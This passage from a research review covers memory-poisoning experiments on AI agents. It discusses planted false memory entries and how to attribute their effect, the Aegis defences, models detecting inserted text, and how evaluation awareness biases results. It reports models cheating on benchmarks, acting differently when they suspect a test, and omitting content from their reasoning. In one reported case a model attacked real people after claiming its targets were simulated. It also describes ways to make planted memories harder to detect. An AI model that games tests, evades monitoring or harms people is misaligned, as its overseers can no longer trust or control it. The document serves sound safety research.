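| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
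| Influence by single removal, Δᵢ and Δⱼ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Ωᵢⱼ | 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

A positive Ω means the entries depend on each other, and a negative Ω means they can substitute for each other. If each entry independently added half of the effect, Ω would be 0.

For the cases designed to mislead only in combination, removing both entries lowered the average score by 0.478, and the average Ω was 0.176. The reductions from removing each entry alone must therefore add up to 0.654, or about 0.33 each. Removing one entry eliminated roughly two-thirds of the joint effect on average, so these cases fall between complete dependence on both entries and simple addition of their separate effects.

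Copies are a practical problem because memory systems produce them on their own. In *MemoryDojo*, the planted text often returned together with copies that the agent had written in later sessions. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how badly this affects single removals by adding false entries to memories built from ten long conversations and looking for the ones that caused wrong answers. Single removal found 68.3% of the false entries that acted alone, but only 12.3% of those that came in redundant pairs. Deleting the entries it identified restored the right answer in 87.2% of the cases with one false entry and 6.3% of those with a redundant pair.

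Their alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be the model's expected score for correctness when it sees the set of entries S. Imagine adding the retrieved entries one by one in a random order, and let P be the set already present when entry i arrives. The entry's share is

ψᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

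Suppose either of two copies of a false entry alone lowers the score by D, and both together also lower it by D. The copy added first causes a loss of D, and the other causes none. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so its share is −D/2. With three copies, each share would be −D/3. Removing one copy at a time would give every copy a share of zero.

Using 16 random orders for each case, *MeClear* found 83.2% of the false entries in redundant pairs, and deleting the entries it selected restored the right answer in 68.4% of those cases. It selected both false entries and nothing else in only 49.1%. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of a large sampling error, but the bound is too loose to be useful for five entries and 16 orders. Even for an error of 0.5, on a scale where correctness runs from 0 to 1, the bound is 1.35, and no probability can exceed 1. Five entries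 have only 32 possible subsets, so a researcher could test them all and avoid sampling error, apart from variation between runs.

An experimenter who planted the entries can usually remove all of them together, along with any later copies, which is simpler than computing the Shapley value. The Shapley value is more useful to someone who doesn't know which entries are false. Audits that replay an incident with one memory removed at a time, as *MemAudit* (2026) does for part of its score, could miss redundant copies.

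### *Utility Under Attack*

*Utility Under Attack*, by Karunanidhi, shows in a single experiment how much these distinctions matter. It tests Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Quantify Labs, where Karunanidhi works. The questions come from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer is somewhere in about 50 sessions of chat history.

For 120 of the questions, another model received the question and its true answer, invented a plausible false answer, and wrote three short user-assistant exchanges stating the false answer. The resulting 360 false entries were about 1.2% of the stored entries. They reused the questions' key words but contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not tune them to the retriever. For each question, the retriever returned 15 entries to Claude Sonnet 5, which had to answer from those entries alone or decline if they did not contain the answer.

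Accuracy fell from 0.850 (102 correct answers) with the clean store to 0.300 (36 correct answers) with the altered one. On average, 20% of the 15 entries retrieved for each question were false. Each question had only three false entries, so the retriever must have returned all three almost every time. A false entry ranked first for every question.

Ordinary variation can't account for a fall this large. An earlier version of the software answered 105 of the same 120 questions correctly from clean memory, which differs from the current version's score by only three. There was no control run with three harmless entries on the same subject, and extra text seems to confuse this model. On questions that require evidence from several sessions, accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.613 when the retriever returned 50 entries instead of 15. But those 35 extra entries lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points,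 whereas the false entries lowered it by 55 points while the total stayed at 15.

The false entries took three of the 15 places, so they may have crowded out true evidence. Karunanidhi later repeated the test with the same questions and false entries but different labels on some of the harmless entries. Accuracy without a defence was again low, at 0.317, even though the retriever had found true evidence for 119 of the 120 questions (99.17%). The model therefore usually answered incorrectly even though it nearly always had both true and false entries. A question may count as covered when the retriever returns any of its evidence, so some questions that need several entries could have lost one, but this could explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy.

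The results don't show how many of the lost answers matched the planted ones. Sonnet 5 could also have declined to answer because the entries contradicted each other, and according to the paper, adoption accounts for only part of the loss. The instruction to use only the retrieved entries encourages adoption, but it doesn't explain why the model would use a false entry over a true one when it has both. The false entries had three advantages: they ranked first, appeared three times and resembled the question. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Removing one of the three false entries would be a poor test, since the other two would still state the false answer.

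### Comparing the same questions

Each version of the experiment uses the same 120 questions, so Karunanidhi compares the results question by question with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of questions that only the first version answers correctly, and c the number that only the second does. Questions that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about the difference, so the test ignores them. If the change between versions has no effect, each of the other questions is equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a fair coin. When b and c differ, with n = b + c and m the smaller of the two, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

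p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n.

In Aegis, the default version of a defence raised the number of correct answers from 36 to 38. Nine answers became correct and seven became incorrect, which is about what chance would produce (p = 0.80). The two versions of the software differed by three questions, because five changed in one direction and two in the other (p = 0.45).

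The paper's main table gives no p-value for the fall from 102 to 36 correct answers, but the totals put an upper limit on it. The model got only 18 questions wrong with the clean store, so at most 18 answers could have gone from wrong to right. In that case, 84 would have gone from right to wrong, and p would be less than one in a billion.

Pairing keeps differences in question difficulty from affecting the comparison. The test also allows for random changes between runs, which should go in both directions about equally unless the researcher first selected the questions that one version answered correctly. But it can't show why the answers changed. A drop in accuracy would give the same p-value whether it was caused by adoption or crowding out.

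### Retained usefulness and success rate

Karunanidhi's main measure is the share of the memory's usefulness that survives:

retained usefulness = accuracy with the altered store / accuracy with the clean store = 0.300 / 0.850 = 35%.

An attack success rate measures how often the model gives the planted answer. An assistant that declined every question would have an attack success rate of zero, which looks like perfect resistance, but its memory would be useless.

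As an extreme example, Gao and colleagues tested a control that blocks every new entry. It reduced the corruption rate to 3.7%, lower than with any real defence they tested. But when a request depended on a legitimate update, agents with this control answered correctly only 2.2% of the time.

The same issue affects what their results show about real defences. One defence compares each new entry with trusted older ones and rejects apparent contradictions. It reduced corruption from 62.6% to 20.1%, while accuracy in clean runs stayed at 93.7%. That accuracy doesn't show how many true updates the defence would reject, such as a new address or a change of chief executive, because the clean runs contain only background entries, which it accepts without checking.

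Planting can also make an agent less accurate on unrelated questions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues asked about the ordinary chat history after the agent had finished its tasks. Accuracy fell after planting with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, but not significantly with Letta or Memora. An attack success rate would not have measured this loss, because the questions had nothing to do with the planted instructions.

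Retained usefulness has a weakness too, because it treats all wrong answers alike. An assistant that says it can't tell how many playlists the user has is less useful than it should be, but it scores the same as one that misleads the user by confidently giving the false number. A study therefore also needs the rate of planted answers and, ideally, the rate of refusals.

### Why content screening stopped nothing

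Aegis screens each new entry before storing it. It checks the format, scans for passwords and other sensitive data, applies rules that detect hostile instructions, and can use a language model to classify the text. This screening stopped none of the 360 false entries.

Karunanidhi also tested the screening on text that does contain hostile instructions, because the result would mean little if the screening were poor. The strongest version caught 83.2% of 250 examples of instructions hidden in outside content. Its false-alarm rate on harmless text containing suspicious words was 3.5%, compared with 42.8% for two of the detectors it was tested against. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for a version without the language model, which caught only 62.0% of the examples.

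Karunanidhi argues that no screening based on content alone could reliably stop such entries. "You have 15 playlists" is an ordinary sentence, and nothing in it shows that the true number is 20. This is convincing for private facts, but a language model used as a screener might well detect the error in a claim like Sydney being Australia's capital from its own knowledge. The argument also excuses the company's product, and the study did not run any of the competing detectors on the false entries.

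The argument also doesn't apply to screening that can compare an entry with others. A defence of this kind, tested by Gao and colleagues, reduced the corruption caused by single false entries from 45.4% to 4.8%. Such a check can detect a contradiction, but it can't distinguish a false entry from a real change without some reason to trust one source more. Dash and colleagues looked at a wider range of attacks and similarly found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

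### A label that gave away the answer

The other defence in Aegis uses provenance labels to rank entries from less trusted channels lower. An entry's score is mainly a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and its level of trust, which is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for "untrusted" sources such as web pages. With weights wₛ for similarity and wₜ for trust, and all else equal, an untrusted entry outranks one from the user's conversations only if its similarity is higher by more than

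0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

At the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this margin is 0.175. The false entries scored 0.32 higher than the true evidence on similarity to the questions, which exceeded the margin. This explains why the default defence gained only two correct answers. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 increased the margin to 0.544, and accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.475 (p = 0.0015).

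Only the false entries had the "untrusted" label. This was a confound, meaning a second difference that could explain the apparent success. A defence that pushed down everything with that label would push down every false entry and nothing else. In real use, the label would be a less reliable sign of falsehood, because most web pages and tool results are not false.

Karunanidhi built two more versions of the store to find out how much this mattered. In one, about 19% of all entries were harmless but labelled "untrusted", so about 94% of the entries with that label were not false. The table shows the results with the defence off and with the stronger weights.

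| Entries labelled "untrusted" | False entries present | Accuracy, defence off | Accuracy, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries only | Yes | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False entries and many harmless ones | Yes | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The true evidence | No | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The defence still worked when most of the untrusted entries were harmless, so it didn't depend on the label identifying only lies. But none of the harmless entries contained the answer to a question, so the label still marked only entries that weren't needed. Pushing the harmless entries down did no harm and probably helped by removing distractions, which may be why accuracy rose even higher than in the original test.

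The remaining version removed this advantage by giving the label to the entries that contained the answers and including no false entries. The retriever had found the evidence for 99.17% of questions, but now found it for none, and the model mostly declined to answer. Correct answers fell from 103 to 5. All 98 answers that changed stopped being correct, which gives p = 2 / 2⁹⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. An attack success rate would have been zero throughout, because there was no false information to adopt.

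In the original test, false entries still made up 8.8% of the retrieved text under the stronger weights, although Karunanidhi concludes that these weights exclude untrusted entries altogether. The false entries probably got through because their wording was so close to the questions. True evidence that was also labelled untrusted never got through, so the defence may block honest sources more effectively than it blocks an attacker who knows what the user will ask.

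None of the three versions combines false entries with true evidence from untrusted sources, which is what a real assistant would face. Karunanidhi expects losses to grow in proportion to the share of evidence from untrusted sources, so an assistant with 10% of its evidence from such sources would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. This follows from the scoring formula but has not been tested directly. The study tests the company's own product, which is a reason for caution about the favourable figures, but less so here because it also reports that the default defence did nothing and that the improved one could make the memory almost useless. The runs on the two additional stores cost $11.22 in total, so expense is rarely a good reason to leave out such a control.

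## How a model can tell that its memory was altered

Removing a planted entry can show that the entry caused an answer, but not whether the model treated it as an ordinary memory. If the model detects that the entry was planted, its answer may be a response to the experiment. The table lists design features that could reveal a planted entry.

| Cue | Example in an assistant's memory |
|---|---|
| A clash with known facts | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
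| A clash with stable preferences | A record of the assistant recommending something it normally advises against |
| A foreign style | One polished paragraph among short notes such as "User is vegetarian" |
| Odd formatting or hidden tags | One entry without the date that the software adds to all the others |
| Implausible names and contact details | A colleague called John Doe whose email address ends in "example.com" |
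| Too convenient a link to the next question | The newest entry gives the user's number of playlists, and the first question asks for it |
| A prompt that mentions tampering | A request to check the notes for interference before answering |

Such a cue is a flaw only if it would be absent from the situation the experiment represents. Real attackers may also write in a style unlike the rest of a user's memory, and a security test that removed the difference would make the attack look harder to notice than it is. Any test of whether text overrides parametric knowledge has to keep the clash with known facts. That clash can also lower adoption without making the model suspect tampering, because models adopt implausible statements less often.

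### A test with harmless preferences

Wang and colleagues tested models for what they call prefill awareness, the ability to recognise text that someone else has inserted into the model's side of a conversation. A model may disown misconduct regardless of who wrote it, so the main experiment used low-stakes preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games.

GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each question had seven wordings and counted for a model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences and also accepted inserted text.

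The researchers altered three kinds of text:

- **Reasoning.** An unfinished train of thought leans towards one option, and the model has to continue it.
- **The start of an answer.** The first 25 words or so commit to an option and stop in mid-sentence.
- **An earlier turn.** A complete earlier answer picks an option, and the user then asks for a final choice.

The inserted text argued for the option the model normally rejects in the opposite-direction version, and for its usual choice in the same-direction version. A model that flags only opposite-direction text may be reacting to an odd opinion rather than to the insertion. For the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, following instructions in a separate session, so the text was not in another model's style.

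Wang and colleagues scored detection and resistance separately. To measure resistance, they used a judge model to check whether the final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. To measure detection, they asked the model, after it had responded, whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They also asked this about untouched conversations, to count false alarms.

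The main measure of detection is

balanced accuracy = (share of altered texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted) / 2.

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on altered reasoning and raised no false alarms. The score is the average of its accuracy on altered and genuine texts, and it was right about every genuine text, so it flagged only about 35% of the altered ones. A model that always answered "me", and so never flagged a text, would score 50%, which makes 67.6% much less impressive than it sounds. A model that flagged 67.6% of altered texts and 32.4% of genuine ones would get the same score, so a study should report both rates.

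Opus 4.5 also flagged about 35% of the altered answer openings, but only 9% of the altered earlier turns. Of the three, an earlier turn is the most like a stored record, because it is complete and the model doesn't have to continue someone else's unfinished sentence.

These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. When the researchers dropped the explanation of tampering and asked only whether the model had written every word, detection fell in every condition. In a separate comparison, letting Opus reason first raised its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning from 72% to 96%. Its balanced accuracy on altered earlier turns rose from near chance to around 70% when it either reasoned first or was told what to look for.

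### Noticing without resisting, and resisting without noticing

Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the opposite-direction reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues report that it resisted without flagging the text in 25% of these tests and flagged the text but followed it in 11%. The other two figures in the table follow from the overall rates.

| | Returned to its usual preference | Followed the inserted text |
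|---|---|---|
| Answered "not me" | about 24% | 11% |
| Answered "me" | 25% | about 40% |

Opus resisted in roughly 69% of the cases that it flagged and 38% of those that it didn't. Resisting may have helped it notice the insertion, rather than the reverse, because the detection question came second. A model that has just reversed itself can see the contradiction and may infer that it didn't write the earlier text. Opus cited such a contradiction in half of its explanations for flagging an earlier turn.

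Detection and resistance diverged more often with the other kinds of text. Opus flagged an altered opening but still followed it in 28% of tests, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%. When earlier turns were altered, it flagged them but still followed them in 4% of tests, and resisted them without flagging them in 28%. Across all the models and conditions, average detection and average resistance had almost no correlation (0.08).

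Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 72%. Rewording had no detectable effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash and little consistent effect on any model's resistance.

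The direction of the argument affected resistance far more. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual choice. Much of this follows from the definition, because a model can "resist" text that supports its usual choice only by abandoning that choice. The result confirms that models return to their usual choices, but it isn't evidence that they recognised the alteration.

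Another test used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. In one case, the inserted turn claimed that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed the verdict and blamed its "first response" for overthinking. In 493 such reversals, Opus essentially never disowned the inserted text. An assistant could reject a false memory while believing it was its own earlier mistake, so a low adoption rate doesn't show that the model recognized the memory as planted.

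Some models rarely flagged inserted text even when its style was absurd. Wang and colleagues rewrote the text in three styles: pirate talk, shouting in capitals, and a cutesy internet dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% to 93% of these texts. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0% of the shouting and 95.7% of the cutesy dialect. They conclude that models which seem unable to detect insertions only need a large enough difference in style. This fits Gemma's results, but Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged no more than 8% of the texts in any of the three styles.

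### Hidden tags, failed work and silence

Longer records of agents at work contain many more cues. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts of software repair, other agent tasks and ordinary chat, and asked models whether the assistant's turns were their own. Opus 4.5 did best on software repair and was near chance on chat, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. If the models had a general ability to recognise their own work, their accuracy would not vary this way with the type of transcript.

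The testing software introduced one cue by accident. When it reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The tags appeared only in the raw request, the exact text sent to the model, and not in the displayed transcript. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking that the messages weren't its own, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. Someone who read only the displayed transcripts might have concluded that Opus had recognised another model's writing.

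A model's stated reason for judging a reply altered also needs checking. In 97% of the altered-reasoning cases that Opus explained, it cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible block of thinking at the start of its reply. But the untouched replies in the paper's printed examples contain the same kind of block, and Opus never called an untouched reply altered. Opus may therefore have detected the altered replies by something other than the block.

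Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded. If a researcher plants a record of a failed task, a model may therefore deny it because the task failed, not because it detected the planting. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful repairs. A test without genuine records would have made it seem very good at detecting planted ones.

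To make the comparison fairer, the researchers took 2,772 items from existing conversations and had 14 models judge either the original assistant turn or a replacement. Opus 4.6 did best, with a 0.80 probability of rating a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original, where chance is 0.5. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. So a model's failure to mention a replacement in an ordinary run is very weak evidence that it couldn't have noticed.

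### What happens inside the model

A possible mechanism comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, who measured how certain models are about the next token while they read different texts. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token v. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that puts 99% on one token and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.06 nats, while an even split between the two gives 0.69.

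Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In the study, a model's entropy on its own output was a quarter to a third of its entropy on other text. The gap between a model's entropy on its own text and on other models' text was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, showed no such gap.

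Part of the explanation is surprise, which for a given token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, so reading it back produces little surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of surprise and showed that changing it changes the entropy of what the model writes next. Text from another source could therefore make a model less certain even if the model doesn't classify the text as foreign.

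The models could also detect when someone had prefilled their response, but through a different mechanism that became active only just before they gave their verdict. A model that answers "not me" to the detection question may therefore have detected the tampering only when asked, so its answer doesn't show that suspicion affected its earlier behaviour.

### How far the findings apply to stored memories

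Wang and colleagues altered the model's own turns, and the main effects that Asvin G. and Lindsey describe also concern a model's own output. Neither study asked a model to pick out a planted entry from a memory store, and such tests appear to be scarce. The closest evidence may come from *Can an LLM dream?*, where an agent marked random text in its stored experiences as corrupted but saved plausible wrong details as fact. Studies in which models flag conflicts are less direct evidence, because a model can say that a document is wrong without suspecting that anyone planted it.

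The findings apply best to false records of the model's own work, such as UK AISI's histories of sabotage or the invented past successes in MPBench, because these records, like a prefill, attribute words or actions to the model. Entries about the user don't, so a model has no reason to expect "The user has 15 playlists" to sound like its own writing, particularly if a separate memory manager wrote all the entries. The model would learn more by comparing such an entry with the rest of the store, since a planted one may differ from the others in length, tone or layout.

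A model may still detect an altered memory partly by recognizing that the wording isn't its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own text even when they presented it as a user's message or without any chat format, although the effect was largest in the assistant's turn. So if a model normally saves its own memories, an entry in someone else's words might cause more surprise. But the measurements used whole responses, and a memory of six or seven words contains much less text to recognize.

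The detection rates of 9% to 35% therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for stored memories, but the experimental design transfers more easily. A researcher could plant false entries in some stores and leave others untouched, record the model's answer to the main question, and only then ask the model which entries, if any, someone else had inserted. True entries in the same style as the false ones would replace the same-direction text. If the model flags both equally often, it is responding to the style rather than the falsehood.

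### Recognising the test

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without suspecting any particular memory entry. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to do so. A model may have this ability even in runs where it never mentions the possibility of a test, much as with inserted turns.

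The most recent evidence suggests that this suspicion is now routine in some frontier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, and the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to an account of the findings in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

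A model can consider the possibility without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal states as well as its words. A judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Subtracting this 43% from the 96% in UK AISI's test would be meaningless, because the two used different scenarios. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the changes in the model's choices, which readers need to know to interpret an adoption rate.

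Two experiments from November changed what models were told about the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when watched. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective shifted the results substantially in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the objective.

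peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the prompt of a task on which models often cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This is quick work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also need not conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added line tells the model roughly what the benchmark measures as well as that it is one.

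A model's guess about what is being tested could matter even more in a planted-memory experiment, where the right answer depends on the task. With the same knowledge, the same model could answer Sydney if it thinks the Sydney question tests whether it uses its notes, or Canberra if it suspects a test of gullibility.

### How suspicion distorts an adoption rate

Suspicion can bias the measured adoption rate in either direction. A suspicious model may reject a statement that it would otherwise have adopted, which makes it look more resistant than it is. It may also act as if it believed the statement because it assumes that the experimenter wants it to use the entry, or that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The measured rate is then too high.

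Let q be the share of runs in which the model is suspicious. Let a be its adoption rate in those runs, and a₀ the rate that the same runs would have had without the suspicion. The error in the overall adoption rate is

q × (a − a₀).

The experimenter never observes a₀, and discarding every run in which the model voices suspicion doesn't generally recover it. The next table describes 1,000 invented runs, 600 with plausible false statements and 400 with implausible ones. Without suspicion, the model would adopt 80% of the plausible statements and 30% of the implausible ones. Implausible statements also make it suspicious more often.

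| | Plausible | Implausible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Adoptions if the model were never suspicious | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Runs in which it is suspicious | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Adoptions if it rejects the statement whenever suspicious | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| Adoptions if it plays along whenever suspicious | 500 | 330 | 830 |

The rate the experimenter wants is 60%. Suppose the model voices its suspicion in half of the 400 suspicious runs, equally often for both kinds of statement. Discarding runs then gives the following results.

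| Runs discarded | Rate if the model rejects when suspicious | Rate if it plays along when suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 83% |
| The 200 with voiced suspicion | 54% | 79% |
| All 400 with any suspicion | 72% | 72% |

Discarding the 200 runs still keeps the runs where the model was suspicious but didn't say so, so the estimate remains wrong. Even if the experimenter could identify and remove every suspicious run, the estimate would be 12 points too high (last row), because most of the discarded runs had implausible statements that the model would rarely have adopted anyway. The statements in the remaining runs are more plausible, so the model adopts them more often.

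Weighting the two kinds of statement by their original proportions would correct the estimate in this invented example, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. But the correction depends on two assumptions that real data rarely justify: that the experimenter knows about every suspicious run, and that, among statements of the same kind, suspicion is unrelated to whether the model would have adopted the statement.

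The model may also be more likely to voice suspicion when it rejects an entry, because it has a rejection to explain, and to keep quiet when it plays along. Discarding runs in which it voices suspicion would then remove mainly rejections. For a model like Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, discarding those runs could leave only 4%.

Several findings suggest that written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to whether a model is suspicious. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests used explicit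 instructions, they don't show how often models hide suspicion without being told to. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

A model can also voice suspicion that a setting is simulated as an excuse for bad behaviour. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. Discarding such runs from a planted-memory study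 could remove the cases in which a false entry led to harm.

A better approach is to vary the cue at random. The experimenter gives some runs the entry with the cue and others the same entry without it, keeps all the runs, and compares the two adoption rates. This measures the effect of that cue even if the model never mentions it, but not the effect of cues that both versions share.

### Making the alteration harder to notice

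Matching the inserted text to the model's own style is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. Wang and colleagues had each model write the inserted text after seeing five of its own ordinary responses. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answer openings, and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell less, which would be expected if it depends mainly on preferences.

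For stored memories, the equivalent is to let the memory system write the planted entry, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. When a model refused to save an entry, they used another model's wording. The style cue was therefore most likely to remain for the models that were most cautious about saving, and it might have made those models look more cautious about using memories too.

The surrounding records need to be realistic too. An entry about playlists stands out less if it sits among months of ordinary notes and several unrelated requests come before the question that depends on it. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source system for alignment evaluations, to simulate realistic deployment environments. Even so, all the models in the Institute's sabotage study could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

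Realistic names and addresses are risky because a convincing invented address might belong to someone. The domain "example.com" is reserved for examples, so an address ending in it looks artificial, but messages sent there reach nobody. After the July incident, it would be reckless to give an agent realistic contact details without also blocking its access to the outside world.

A researcher can check for format differences with little effort by saving the raw requests from a clean run and an altered run and comparing them character by character. Apart from the planted entry, the text sent at the first retrieval should be identical, including tags, dates, spacing and the order of entries. This comparison would have revealed the hidden tags in the reloaded transcripts, but it can't reveal a cue in the meaning of the text, such as an entry that answers the next question too neatly.

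Realism scoring is meant to catch those cues before the experiment begins. A judge model sees planted stores mixed with genuine ones and rates how likely each is to be real. If it ranks genuine stores above planted ones about half the time, it has found no usable difference. If it does better, its explanations may suggest what to fix. However, the judge may notice different things from the model under test, and asking for a rating hints that some of the material is artificial. Keeping only the highest-scoring cases also changes which statements the study tests, just as discarding suspicious runs does, so rewriting low-scoring cases is safer than dropping them.

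Researchers should ask about tampering only after they have recorded the answer or action they want to measure. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its text might not be its own, its resistance to opposite-direction text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. But when its earlier turns were untouched, it departed from its own previous answer in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning. A warning can thus also make a model less likely to rely on genuine records. A realistic test should still keep any warning that the product carries, such as the one in Claude's memory instructions.

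In an experiment that runs over many sessions, even a late question can affect the results, because the agent may save an entry such as "The user asked whether my notes had been tampered with", which would then be available in every later session. The researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation and the memory store, asking the question in the copy, and continuing the experiment with the original.

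## What graders, auditors and readers need to see

Researchers should not tell the person or judge model scoring a response whether it came from a clean run or an altered one. Auditors need that information, along with which entry was planted, what the system stored, and what the retriever returned. Researchers can meet both needs by giving each response a random code and keeping the key in a separate file until scoring ends.

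| Material | Grader | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the response | Yes | Yes |
| The right and planted answers, under neutral labels | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the run was clean or altered | No | Yes |
| The stored text and the retrieved text | No | Yes |
| The identifier of each planted entry | No | Yes |
| Other graders' scores | Only after scoring ends | Yes |

### How the condition leaks

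A transcript that includes the false memory, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", is the most obvious way a grader can learn that a run was altered. A file name such as "altered_017" also reveals this, as does a folder in which all the clean responses come first.

A response can itself reveal what was in the assistant's memory, for example by including "Your notes say Sydney." The researcher should keep that sentence, because graders need it to tell whether the assistant is reporting the note or adopting it. Mixing in responses from runs with a true entry helps hide which entries were false, since those responses may mention the notes too. The researcher can also ask graders to guess the condition after they score each response. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

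Knowing whether a run was clean or altered affects grading most when the response is unclear. A grader who expects adoption is more likely to count "I have Sydney down, though you may want to check" as adoption. Suppose planting has no effect, and the model gives the planted answer in 10% of both clean and altered runs. The grader catches 90% of these answers in both kinds of run, but also wrongly marks some other responses as planted, 2% of them in clean runs and 8% in altered runs. The measured rates are then 10.8% in clean runs and 16.2% in altered runs, an apparent effect of 5.4 percentage points.

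If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the result is less misleading. Let a be the share of planted answers the grader catches and f the share of other answers the grader wrongly marks as planted. Then

measured difference = (a − f) × true difference,

so an ordinary grader's errors shrink a real effect but can't create one on average. Blinding doesn't remove errors, but it makes them less likely to depend on the condition.

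A grader who knows only the condition can also match human labels fairly well. In the *MemPoison* benchmark of Gao and colleagues, labelling every clean response "right" and every altered one "planted", without reading any, would match 78.5% of the benchmark's labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar shortcut in a set of answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the human ratings. The judge models, which read the answers, matched 65.0% to 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the rule. A planted-memory study could likewise compare its judges with a rule based only on whether each run was clean or altered.

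### Blind judges and fixed rubrics

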